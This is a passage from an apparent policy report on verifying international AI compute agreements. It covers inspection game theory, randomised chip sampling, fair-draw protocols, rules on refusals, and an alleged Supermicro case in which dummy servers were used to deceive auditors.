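Suppose the inspector commits to visiting just over 20% of the time. Cheating then loses the operator money on average, so the operator complies, and the inspector's average loss falls from 1.33 to about 0.2, the cost of the visits. A heavier penalty would let the inspector visit less often and still deter cheating.

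The commitment is hard to keep because once the operator reliably complies, each visit looks like a waste, and a government short of money may start skipping visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a remedy in which the inspector uses a "roulette wheel" with a verifiable probability to decide whether to make each visit. The inspector publishes the odds but not the result, so the operator cannot tell when a visit will come.

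Nuclear safeguards already work partly this way. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) model an inspector who tells the operator the safeguards procedures beforehand, and conclude that the operator will comply under reasonable assumptions. A chip inspectorate could similarly publish its sample sizes and average number of visits.

### How much detection is enough to deter

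In the game above, an operator who is caught loses the gain from cheating. An operator who has trained a forbidden model may well keep it, because copying the weights is easy. Cheating then fails to pay only if

detection probability × penalty > gain

The detection probability here is for the whole run, so it accounts for the chance that no inspector comes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar condition for companies under data-protection law.

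The table applies the condition to the example facility. It assumes one certain visit and examinations that always work.

| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Detection probability needed | Chips to examine, run on 14,300 | Chips to examine, run on 2,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 50% | 5 | 25 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 11 | 56 |
| 1.05 | 95% | 20 | 106 |
| 1 or less | Impossible | – | – |

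A very small sample is enough to deter the operator if the penalty is large, but if the penalty is smaller than the gain from cheating, even examining every chip in the building would not be.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in AI development agreed by two rival countries. In its example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances without being caught in time, and 1.0 if both race openly. If a country is caught advancing, the only punishment is that its rival restarts development too. A secret advance then has an average payoff of 3.2(1 − P) + 1.0P, where P is the chance of being caught in time. This equals 2.5 when P is about 32%, so cheating is unprofitable if P is higher than that.

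Deterrence at that level still leaves a large risk if a government miscalculates or cheats anyway, because 68% of secret advances would succeed. In Gan's model, reducing that figure to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring, which is four and a half times the most that either country would pay for. Chip sampling at a known site is much easier to improve. Sampling three chips gives a detection probability above 32% for the 14,300-chip run, and sampling 20 gives 95%. An inspector already at the facility has little reason to stop at three, especially since nobody knows the operator's real payoffs.

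### Saving visits for later

Dresher's game also limits the number of visits. Suppose the inspector can make m visits over n quarters, and the operator can cheat in at most one quarter. A visit exposes cheating only if both happen in the same quarter. The operator can count the visits already made. The inspector scores +1 for catching the operator, −1 for missing a violation and 0 if there is none.

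Such a game can be solved by starting with the smallest case and working backwards. Suppose there are two quarters and one visit, and the operator does not cheat in the first quarter. If the inspector has already used the visit, the operator is free to cheat in the second quarter, for a score of −1. If the inspector has saved it, the second quarter can be covered, so the operator will not cheat and the score is 0. An inspector who visits in the first quarter with probability p therefore has an average score of −p if the operator waits, and p − (1 − p) if the operator cheats immediately. These are equal when p is 1/3, which gives an average score of −1/3. That score becomes an entry in the payoff table for three quarters, and so on.

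The general solution uses C(n, m), the number of ways to choose m items from n, and the sum s(n, m) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m). The inspector's average score is −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m), and the probability of a visit in the first quarter is s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m). Dresher found the scores, and von Stengel later added the visit probabilities. The scores and probabilities for four quarters are as follows.

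| Visits in the year | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | −0.60 |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 55% | 73% | −0.27 |
| 3 | 47% | 73% | 87% | 93% | −0.07 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The visits come late because the operator can cheat safely once the last one is over. Announcing the plan doesn't remove this problem. In von Stengel's extension of Maschler's game, the operator complies until the last visit and cheats immediately afterward.

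A fixed annual quota is therefore a poor design. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency and use a public randomising device. If the inspector has a 50% chance of visiting in each quarter, regardless of earlier visits, the average is still two visits a year. But the operator never knows that the year's visits are used up, and cheating in any quarter gives the inspector an average score of 0 instead of −0.27. The inspectorate would need to be able to make three or four visits in about 31% of years.

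Negotiators may still insist on a quota. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three test-ban inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. *The Upper Risk of an Inspection Agreement* proposes judging treaty proposals by the value of the game they create. If there were 20 ambiguous tremors a year, Dresher's formula would give the inspector an average score of −0.72 with three inspections and −0.37 with seven, so the four extra inspections would have roughly halved the inspector's expected loss.

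Chip inspections differ from Dresher's game because the logs preserve evidence, so a visit in December can expose a run that ended in March. If the logs survive, one year-end inspection of 80 chips is at least as likely to have exposed the year's runs by then as four quarterly inspections of 20 each. More frequent visits mainly bring earlier detection.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) describes the IAEA's core purpose as timely detection of diverted nuclear material. The IAEA's goals for detection time range from one month for separated plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. By the same logic, the interval between chip inspections should depend on how quickly an operator could finish a forbidden run.

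### Training slowly on fewer chips

An operator could use fewer chips for longer, so that each round of sampling is less likely to include one of them. Shavit shows that this hardly helps the operator avoid detection, because a longer run is also exposed to more rounds of sampling.

Suppose a run at normal speed uses a share b of the chips and faces one round of s examinations. If it takes k times as long, it uses a share b/k but faces k rounds. Its detection probability is

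p = 1 − (1 − b/k)^(ks)

As k grows, (1 − b/k)^k rises from 1 − b towards e^(−b), so p never falls below 1 − e^(−bs). At the example facility, with b at 14% and samples of 20, that minimum is 94.1%. Shavit started from a detection probability of 90%, tried runs up to 100 times longer with b as high as 20%, and found that the probability never fell by as much as 5%.

The next table shows a test of the result on the example facility, where inspectors sample 20 chips every 90 days. It covers 10^26 operations performed after the run passed the limit, so that every snapshot is evidence.

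| Length | Chips used | Rounds | Chance that a single round detects it | Chance of detection by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 14,300 | 1 | 95% | 95.3% |
| 180 days | 7,100 | 2 | 77% | 94.7% |
| 360 days | 3,600 | 4 | 51% | 94.4% |
| 720 days | 1,800 | 8 | 30% | 94.3% |

The result holds only if the logs survive at least until the next round, the rounds continue, and each sample is a fresh draw from the whole list. If the inspections stopped after the first round, the chance of detecting the 360-day run would be only 51%. It would also stay at 51% if the inspector examined the same 20 chips every time, and an operator who noticed the pattern could avoid those chips.

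A slow run can also stay hidden for longer. The chance of detecting the 360-day run is 51% within 90 days, 76% within 180 and 89% within 270, so about one such run in nine would still be hidden three months before it finished. If the first round of inspection detects the run, though, three-quarters of the training remains. The 90-day run is more likely to be detected quickly, but it has already finished by then.

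Shavit proves that an operator gains nothing by using more chips for less time, and the proof also covers moving a run from one group of chips to another partway through. The published proof contains an incorrect derivative, but the conclusion holds because the correct derivative, 1 − (1 + y)e^(−y), is never negative. Here y = ft, where f is the number of snapshots a day and t is the number of days. The proof assumes that the inspector draws the sample after the run has ended.

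### Regular dates and short notice

If the logs are secure, an operator gains little from knowing when inspectors will come. Predictable dates become dangerous when the operator can destroy or remove the evidence between visits. With visits exactly 90 days apart, such an operator could start just after one, train on about 16,100 chips for 80 days, and use the last ten days to get rid of the evidence. If each day instead had a 1-in-90 chance of a visit, the chance of at least one visit during the run would be 59%. But random visits can leave long gaps, so a sensible schedule might combine them with a guaranteed visit every few months.

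Short notice limits what the operator can do once a visit has been announced. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement allows it to carry out some routine inspections at random and without notice. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that many states have accepted, inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but this can fall to two hours for another part of a site they are already visiting. Baker found no known major failures of the IAEA system where the Additional Protocol was in force. But the protocol also covers more kinds of facility and makes it politically easier to investigate suspicious sites, so short notice may not be the reason.

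The difference between two hours and 24 could matter at a data center. The 14,300-chip run fills about 3,600 server trays. If a worker could replace a tray in ten minutes, 25 workers could replace them all in 24 hours, but finishing in two hours would take about 300.

### Dividing the sample among sites

An inspector responsible for several sites must decide whether to examine a few chips at each or many at one. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses this choice for two inspected parties. The inspector should spread the effort across both if each additional unit adds less to the detection probability than the one before, and concentrate it on one party chosen at random if each adds more.

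Spreading the sampled chips across sites works better than concentrating them at one, because the first few chips examined at a site add the most to the chance of detection. Suppose an operator has four facilities like the one in the example and hides the 14,300-chip run in one of them. If the inspector can examine only 20 chips, taking five from each facility gives a 53% chance of detection. Taking all 20 from one facility chosen at random gives 24%.

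Travel costs change how many facilities an inspector should visit. Suppose that visiting a facility costs as much as examining 15 chips, and that the whole budget would cover 60 examinations. Visiting all four facilities would then leave no money for examinations. Visiting three at random and examining five chips at each gives a 40% chance of detection. Visiting two and examining 15 chips at each gives 45%, and visiting one and examining 45 chips gives 25%, so visiting two is best.

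The sites may also be worth different amounts to the operator. Researchers model this kind of problem with Stackelberg security games. A defender divides limited guards among targets, and an attacker who can observe the defender's random strategy picks one to attack. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) reports that these games have worked well in real security operations and proposes using them for AI oversight.

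For example, suppose a forbidden run would be worth 10 to the operator at a large site and 4 at a small one. The penalty is 40, the operator keeps the model even if caught, and a visit always exposes the run. To deter cheating at both sites, the inspector has to visit the large one with a probability above 25% and the small one with a probability above 10%. If the two probabilities can add up to only 20%, the best division is 17.5% for the large site and 2.5% for the small one, which leaves the operator with an expected gain of 3 from cheating at either site. An equal split would leave an expected gain of 6 at the large site.

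Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. But if inspectors announced that smaller clusters were exempt, an operator would know where to train, so even a low chance of inspection there would be useful. *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes* (Berinati and Henry, 1980) addresses a related military problem, comparing ways to sample the American MX missile's shelters for hidden extra missiles.

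Inspectors should also keep some capacity in reserve to follow up on tips. Scher and colleagues consider challenge inspections a critical part of their draft treaty, and argue that people working on a secret project may report it because they fear the technology. The operator can't plan around a challenge inspection by studying the sampling schedule.

### Collusion between operators

Several companies could share a forbidden run so that each uses only a small fraction of its chips. Suppose ten companies each own a facility like the one in the example and contribute 1,430 chips to a 14,300-chip run. An inspector who examines 20 chips at one company has a 25% chance of finding the run. Examining 20 chips at each of the ten companies raises the chance to 94%.

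If several companies split a training run, the calculation is the same as for a slow run, with companies in place of rounds. Collusion therefore gives them little advantage if inspectors sample all of them at the usual rate. It helps them if inspectors visit only companies they already suspect, or if one participant is outside the inspection system. The rule also has to count the total computation of a joint run, because otherwise each company could truthfully say that its own part was below the limit.

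Sharing a run also increases the risk from whistleblowers, since staff at any of the companies might report the scheme in return for leniency.

### When the threat of detection is not enough

Inspection games give precise answers only because someone chose the payoffs. Gan says no evidence guides his figures for the value of survival and strategic control. If an operator values a forbidden model at twice what the inspector assumed, the detection probability needed for deterrence doubles. If that probability was already above 50%, it would now have to exceed 100%, so no sample could deter the operator.

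A penalty also has to be one that somebody would impose. In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating restarts its own program only if racing is better for it than waiting. His figures give racing a value of 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the country would restart. But a country more afraid of the race than of falling behind would not, and its rival could ignore the threat. Some writers want stronger punishments. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for states to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, but argues that the shared danger of an arms race may be enough enforcement once political leaders understand it.

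The most difficult case is a state that is willing to be caught once the model exists. Daley notes that a large enough lead in AI might give a lasting, decisive advantage, in which case the leading country would have little reason to join a monitoring agreement. A state that expects such an advantage may accept sanctions after the run in order to get it.

Inspectors can still influence that state if they find the run early enough for others to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much a country improves its chance of winning the race by being the first to break the agreement. If verification is nearly immediate, a cheating country may have only hours to do something decisive.

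The time available to detect cheating also shrinks as countries build more computing capacity. In Gan's example, a country that starts cheating at the beginning of a pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it starts two years later, it needs only 5.7 months, because its computing capacity has kept growing even though its models have not improved. After month 18.9, neither country will pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. An inspection interval that is adequate when an agreement begins may therefore be too long two years later.

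At the example facility, the inspector could draw 20 chips every 30 days instead of every 90, which would raise the number of examinations from about 80 a year to 240. If undeclared runs were forbidden well below the final limit, so that early snapshots also counted as evidence, the first round would have a 94% chance of exposing the 14,300-chip run. Other governments would then have about 60 days to act before the run finished.

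## Drawing the sample so that neither side can predict or steer it

An inspector who has decided to check 20 chips on a given date must still choose them in a way that both sides accept as fair. The operator must not know the selection in advance, and the inspector must not be able to target particular machines while calling the choice random. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets the same two goals for audits in general and adds that a fair draw protects auditors from accusations of bias.

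If the operator can predict all 20 chips in the sample, the chance of detecting the 14,300-chip run falls from 95% to zero, because the operator can use other chips for the run. If the operator can predict ten of them, the chance falls to 78%. Learning the selection early helps the operator even after the run has ended, because a random sample of 20 contains about three of the run's chips on average, and the operator has to doctor or replace only those.

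A random sample of 20 chips has a 1.4% chance of including one from a particular rack. An inspector who can steer the draw can raise that chance to 100%, perhaps to get close to a competitor's most valuable model. A bribed inspector can also hide a violation by steering the sample away from the run's 199 racks. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) warns that a dishonest auditor with inside help could find too few faults or too many.

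### Committing to numbers before revealing them

Two parties who distrust each other can produce a random result together if each commits to a choice before seeing the other's. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagines a divorced couple in different cities deciding who gets the car. Alice picks a whole number, puts it through a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and sends Bob the output. Bob guesses whether the number is odd or even. Alice then reveals the number, and Bob checks that it gives the output she sent.

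This works only if the output gives no hint of the answer and Alice can't find a second number that fits it. Blum's full version relies on the difficulty of factoring a 160-digit number. Computers can now factor numbers of that length, so modern versions usually rely on hashes.

In an inspection, each side would pick a long random number and publish its hash. Once both hashes were published, each side would reveal its number and check the other's number against its hash. A program would then draw the sample, using a hash of the two numbers together as the seed. The seed is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal.

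The weakness is that whoever reveals last can work out the sample before the other side does. An operator who reveals last and dislikes the sample can claim a computer fault and ask for a new draw. If a single draw has detection probability p and the operator can get up to k draws, the probability falls to p^k. In the example, one retry lowers it from 95% to 91%, and 14 retries lower it to 49%.

Blum's answer was a judge who could force both parties to finish. Extra rounds of messages cannot fully replace the judge. In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, Cleve (1986) proved that at least one party in any two-party coin flip can bias the result by quitting early. If honest parties always agree on the result, the bias is at least 1/(8r + 2), where r is the number of rounds, so ten rounds leave a bias of at least 1.2 percentage points.

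*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) reduces the problem by having participants commit in two layers. Revealing the first layer sets a random order for revealing the second, so nobody can arrange to go last. With only two parties, though, a cheater would still go last about half the time. The protocol also requires a deposit to give participants a financial reason to behave. An inspection agreement could also treat a failure to reveal as a violation, much as Shavit would treat any refusal to cooperate.

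### Delay functions

Another solution is to make the result slow to compute, so that nobody knows it when deciding whether to reveal. *A random zoo* (Lenstra and Wesolowski, 2015) described a hash that can be made as slow as desired but is quick to check. Later designs, called verifiable delay functions, require a long chain of steps that must be done in order, so having a data center full of chips does little to speed them up.

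An attacker with faster hardware can shorten the delay. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, found that many proposed delays of a few seconds are too short if an attacker can profit by buying faster machines. Those proposals are for blockchains, which need new random numbers constantly, whereas an inspection can use a longer delay. If both sides must reveal within one minute and the function takes an hour on ordinary hardware, a cheater would need a machine 60 times as fast.

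### Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule. The two sides can agree to use the number it will publish at noon next Tuesday, which neither of them controls.

NIST runs a public randomness beacon that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value carries a signature, a timestamp and a hash of the previous value, so NIST can't change an old one without detection. But users have to trust NIST not to know the values beforehand. Kelsey and colleagues describe how corrupted beacon software could generate its numbers from a secret key, and anyone holding the key could then predict them. China might reasonably object to an inspection that depended on an American agency's beacon.

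Kelsey and colleagues therefore describe how to combine two beacons. Each publishes a hash of a secret number and reveals the number in its next message. A seed made from both is safe if at least one beacon is honest.

The drand beacon divides trust among independent organisations. Each holds a share of a secret key, and a minimum number of them must sign a message together to produce each value. drand's *Cryptography* explains that any smaller group can neither predict nor bias the result. A group that meets the minimum could compute future values but could not choose them, because each message has only one valid signature. One drand network has published a value every three seconds since August 2023 (drand, 2023).

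The newest beacons use quantum physics. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Colorado that measures pairs of entangled photons at two stations 110 metres apart. The statistics of the measurements can show that nobody could have known the results beforehand. NIST makes the measurements, the University of Colorado processes them, and drand supplies another random number after both have committed to the data. The beacon succeeded in 7,434 of its first 7,454 attempts. Users still have to assume that the equipment recorded the measurements faithfully, so a suspicious government would gain more from the division of work among several parties than from the physics.

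### Verifiable random functions

With a public beacon, the operator learns the selection as soon as the inspector does. A verifiable random function lets the inspector make the draw privately and prove later that it was fair. *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* (Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, RFC 9381, August 2023) describes it as a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The holder can also produce a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key. Each input has only one valid output.

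The inspector would publish the public key, wait for an agreed beacon value, and run that value through the function to get the sample. The operator sees the same beacon value but can't work out the sample without the secret key. On arrival, the inspector would hand over the list of chips with the proof. The same method could decide which site to visit or whether to visit at all.

The inspector must fix the key before the beacon value is published. Otherwise, the inspector could try many keys and keep one that gave a convenient sample. Some versions guarantee a single output only if the holder generated the key honestly, so the two sides should choose a version without that limitation. The inspector should also have to disclose every draw eventually, including those that didn't lead to a visit, to prevent the inspector from discarding draws until one selected the desired machines.

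### Rolling dice in public

Election officials in Colorado use a much simpler method. Since 2017, they have chosen ballots for audits by rolling ten-sided dice at a public meeting. Counties submit their lists of stored ballots before the first roll. Twenty rolls give a 20-digit seed, and a published program that anyone can run turns it into a list of ballots to check by hand.

Each side could bring its own dice to a chip inspection. Both sides roll under cups, lift the cups at the same time, add the two digits and keep the last digit of the sum, so a 7 and an 8 give 5. If one side's dice are fair, the result is random even if the other side's are loaded, provided neither side can see or change a roll before the cups are lifted. Neither side has to trust any software until the seed exists, which may matter a lot to governments that suspect each other of hacking.

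### A protocol for the example facility

The following procedure adapts the one that Kelsey and colleagues recommend for audits. It combines a number from each side with a beacon value that appears after both numbers are public.

1. The operator numbers the 100,800 chips from 0 to 100,799, rack by rack, and records each serial number. Once the inspector has checked the list, both sides sign a hash of it. The hash also covers a random string, so that outsiders can't work out the contents by guessing.
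2. The two sides publish the rule for the draw. It contains the program, the sample size of 20, the beacon and the time of the value they will use, and what happens if the beacon fails or the operator refuses a chip.
3. Each side picks a secret random number and publishes a hash of that number together with its own name, so that neither can copy the other's hash.
4. Both sides reveal their numbers by 11:50. If one fails to do so, the program uses zero in its place.
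5. The beacon publishes its value at noon. The program hashes together the list's hash, the rule's hash, the two numbers and the beacon value to get the seed.
6. The program hashes the seed with the number 1, divides the result by 100,800 and takes the remainder as a chip number. It repeats this with 2, 3 and so on, skipping repeats, until it has 20 chips.

If the first remainder is 41,233, for example, the first chip is in position 49 of rack 572, counting both from zero. Because the hashes are 512 bits long, taking remainders favours some chips over others only negligibly. If chips differ in speed, the faster ones can have more than one number.

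Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published values and get the same 20 positions, so a third country could check the draw even if it suspected the operator and the inspector of working together. The serial numbers can stay confidential.

A side gains nothing by withholding its number in step 4, because nobody knows the beacon value yet. Using a beacon gets around Cleve's result by adding a third participant. Cleve notes that earlier protocols were designed to keep the bias negligible when fewer than half of the participants cheat. If the sides can't agree on a beacon, they could put their combined numbers through a delay function instead.

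### Why the list must be fixed first

An operator who could rearrange the list after seeing the 20 chip numbers would assign those numbers to chips that took no part in the run. Including the list's hash in the seed prevents this, since any change to the list produces 20 different numbers. But if the operator could still edit the list after the other values were public, it could try different orders until one gave a sample with none of the run's 14,300 chips. About one order in 21 would work. If the run had used half the facility, about one in a million would work, and a computer could still find one easily.

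The same trick works with anything else that feeds into the seed, including the time of the beacon value. A beacon that publishes every minute offers 1,440 values a day, and about 68 of them would give a harmless sample. Kelsey and colleagues therefore want users to specify everything in advance. For users who can't publish the plan beforehand, they recommend the value at noon, preferably on the first of the month, so that nobody can suspect them of choosing a time to get the sample they want.

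A fixed list is only useful if the chips stay in their listed locations, so the operator has to stop moving them before the draw.

### How New START inspectors chose missiles

Arms-control inspectors have usually chosen items themselves instead of drawing lots. New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011 and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but named the base only after the team had landed. At a missile base, the host reported how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads.

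The host could not predict which missile the inspectors would pick, and the inspectors could use satellite images or other intelligence to choose a suspicious one. The inspectors' control over the choice did little harm, because the host could cover the warheads before the count. If one missile in ten had carried an undeclared warhead, ten random picks would have had a 65% chance of including at least one such missile. Nobody can calculate such a figure for picks based on judgment.

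A chip inspectorate could select chips both at random and on suspicion. The inspector might name two or three extra chips, as long as these did not count towards the random 20. The operator would be more likely to accept this if examining a chip revealed only hashes.

The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. In August 2022, Russia withdrew all its sites from inspection, citing Western travel restrictions, under a treaty provision allowing temporary exemptions in exceptional cases. The United States declared Russia in breach of the treaty in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

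In April 2023, Baker counted New START's verification system among those with no known major failure to detect a violation. The method of selecting missiles seems to have worked for as long as inspectors could use it, but an exemption with no firm limit let one side stop the inspections.

### Refusals and exemptions

An operator may have honest reasons to refuse inspection of a particular chip, which might be running a hospital's system or holding a customer's confidential data. But if operators can refuse after the sample is drawn, a cheating operator can exclude exactly the chips that would expose the training run.

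The figures in the table hold if the operator refuses only chips from the 14,300-chip run and the inspector replaces each refused chip with another chosen at random. The last column gives the total number of chips the inspector must draw, including refused ones, to restore a 95% chance of detection.

| Refusals allowed | Chance of detection when 20 chips are examined | Chips to draw for 95% |
|---|---|---|
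| 0 | 95% | 20 |
| 1 | 82% | 32 |
| 2 | 62% | 43 |
| 3 | 42% | 53 |
| 5 | 13% | 72 |

Allowing three refusals without penalty is enough to reduce the chance of detection below 50%. This also holds for smaller runs, because any sample sized for a 95% chance of detection contains only about three involved chips on average. A scheme can allow one or two refusals if the inspector plans a larger sample from the start, but it can't allow refusals for a seemingly modest share of the sample, such as a quarter.

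If an operator refuses access to a chip used in a large training run, replacing it with one other chip rewards the refusal, since the new chip probably wasn't used in the run. One remedy is to take the replacement from the same rack. If the run filled whole racks, the replacement was almost certainly used in it too. An operator could get around this by mixing chips used in the run with other chips in each rack, or by refusing access to the whole rack.

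A better rule would add 12 random chips for every refusal. Those 12 would include an average of 1.7 chips from the run, so an operator who refuses one incriminating chip would usually have to refuse more. Even with no limit on refusals, the operator would escape only about 11% of the time. The rest of the time, refusals would multiply until they were strong evidence of a violation. An honest operator with one sensitive chip would face 12 more examinations, or about three days' work for one inspector at Shavit's rate.

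Exemptions agreed before the draw reduce the chance of detection much less than refusals after it, provided they cover few chips. Suppose the operator declares 1,000 chips off limits in advance and uses all of them for the run. The run's other 13,300 chips are still among the 99,800 that the inspector can sample, and 20 draws have a 94% chance of finding at least one. One refusal after the draw lowers the chance to 82%. An agreement should therefore cap the number of exempt chips and make operators name them before anyone knows the sample.

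As with exempt military sites, the cap should be too low for a forbidden run to finish in a reasonable time. Shavit suggests that inspectors use their leverage to bring a growing share of the exempt chips into the scheme.

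## Keeping the selected chips in place until they are examined

A fair draw is of little use if the operator can change the selected chips before the inspector examines them. Cheating is easiest once the sample is announced, because an operator with a run to hide then has to replace only the three or so incriminating chips in a sample of 20, instead of all 14,300. At ten minutes a tray, one worker could do that in half an hour.

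Smugglers at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach allegedly exploited the same interval between selection and inspection. When US customs officers flagged a shipping container for inspection, trucking executives paid drivers above the usual rate to take it to a warehouse first, according to the car-news site MotorBiscuit. There, conspirators broke the official seal, swapped the cargo for filler and fitted a counterfeit seal, so customs officers could miss the smuggled goods even when they had picked the right container.

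### The effect on the sample size

Let r be the share of incriminating chips that the operator can replace without the inspector noticing. Each draw then exposes the run with probability bq(1 − r), and the detection probability becomes

p = 1 − (1 − bq(1 − r))^s

The table applies this to the 14,300-chip run, with q = 1.

| Share replaced unseen (r) | Chance of detection with 20 chips | Chips needed for 95% |
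|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 20 |
| 50% | 77% | 41 |
| 75% | 51% | 83 |
| 90% | 25% | 210 |
| 99% | 3% | about 2,100 |

Replacing 90% of the incriminating chips has the same effect as examinations that work only 10% of the time. If the operator can replace all of them, no sample is large enough to detect the training run.

The formula assumes that the operator can replace a fixed share of the selected chips, regardless of sample size. In practice, the operator may only have time to replace a fixed number, in which case a larger sample helps much more. If the operator can replace three chips unseen, a sample of 20 has a 31% chance of detecting the run, but a sample of 53 has a 95% chance. Slowing each replacement therefore helps inspectors, even if they can't prevent replacements altogether.

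### The Supermicro-linked case

A criminal case in Manhattan gives an unusually detailed picture of how people might deceive inspectors of AI hardware. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment (case number 1:26-cr-00100).

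Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw is next due in court on 3 May 2027, and the judge will sentence Sun on 8 September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Sun must testify if prosecutors ask him to. No jury has reached a verdict, so the details below are allegations, and Sun's plea does not prove the case against the other two.

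Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the three men had deceived the company, and in August the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

In the alleged scheme, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the company posed as the final user, had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes, and sent them on to China. Servers worth at least $510 million were shipped this way over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

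Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as the orders grew, so it put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases. In late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor to carry out the inspection (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*).

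A stricter audit followed in August 2025. By then the real servers had allegedly gone to China, so the defendants filled the buyer's warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. Sun planned for about 100 workers, forklift operators and a shuttle bus. The Supermicro employee responsible for the audit was allegedly elsewhere while it took place, enjoying entertainment that the buyer paid for.

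The figure of 2,107 servers, which some reports attribute to "an inspection", comes from this company audit. It is not a count by US officials or the number of servers that went to China. According to the indictment, Sun messaged Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly placed new orders within days.

The US government made its own check in December 2025, when the Commerce Department sent an officer to confirm that the buyer still had the servers. The day before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly reused some of the dummies, moving labels and serial-number stickers after loosening them with a hair dryer. Sun then allegedly posed as an employee of the buyer's law firm and answered the officer's questions. Surveillance cameras had recorded the relabelling, and the arrests followed three months later.

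Each control had a different weakness:

| Control | How the defendants allegedly got round it, or tried to | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the buyer | False records and leases | Visit the data center and measure its space and power |
| Holds on shipments | Managers with an interest in the sales pressed for their removal | Let only an independent body lift a hold |
| Audit in late 2024 | Chang chose a friendly auditor | Have an outside body assign the auditor |
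| Audit in August 2025 | Dummies, while the buyer paid for the absent auditor's entertainment | Attend in person and start up servers chosen at random |
| Government check in December 2025 | Real labels on dummies, and a false identity for Sun | Read each chip's identity electronically |

Powering on a random server would have been an easy test, since a non-working replica cannot start. If all 2,107 units were dummies, the first attempt would have failed. If one in ten were dummies, trying 29 would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single failure could be an ordinary fault, so the inspector would then open the machine. If a server did start, the inspector could list its chips and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's shipping records.

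This test works even if many of the servers are real. EconoTimes describes a separate Taiwanese indictment alleging that 74 of 130 servers went to China. If a buyer had replaced those 74 with dummies, turning on four of the 130 servers at random would have had a 97% chance of exposing the fraud. The warehouse would need a suitable power supply, which inspectors could bring.

The Supermicro audits only checked whether the hardware was present. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run has a harder task, because even a real, working chip can serve as a decoy if it wasn't used in the run.

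### Replacing a selected chip

The most direct defence is to stop all movement of chips before anyone knows the sample. At the example facility, inspectors would take up positions in the halls and at the exits in the morning, and at noon the beacon would publish the value that determines the sample. From then on, the operator could not open or move a selected rack without an inspector present.

If chips failed at the rate Meta recorded in its 54-day training run, the example facility would have about 48 hardware failures a day, and freezing the whole building would prevent anyone from repairing them. The 20 selected racks would have only about two failures every three days. A sensible rule would be to freeze those racks completely and allow escorted repairs elsewhere.

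Some of the selected chips may have to wait days to be examined. At two hours a chip, five inspectors could examine 20 chips in a working day, so the cautious sample of 105 would take more than five days. Seals can protect the racks in the meantime. The inspector closes the front and back of each rack with a seal that has a unique, hard-to-copy pattern, photographs it, and compares it with the photograph before opening the rack. The comparison matters because a counterfeit seal will pass if the inspector checks only that it is unbroken, as the Long Beach case shows.

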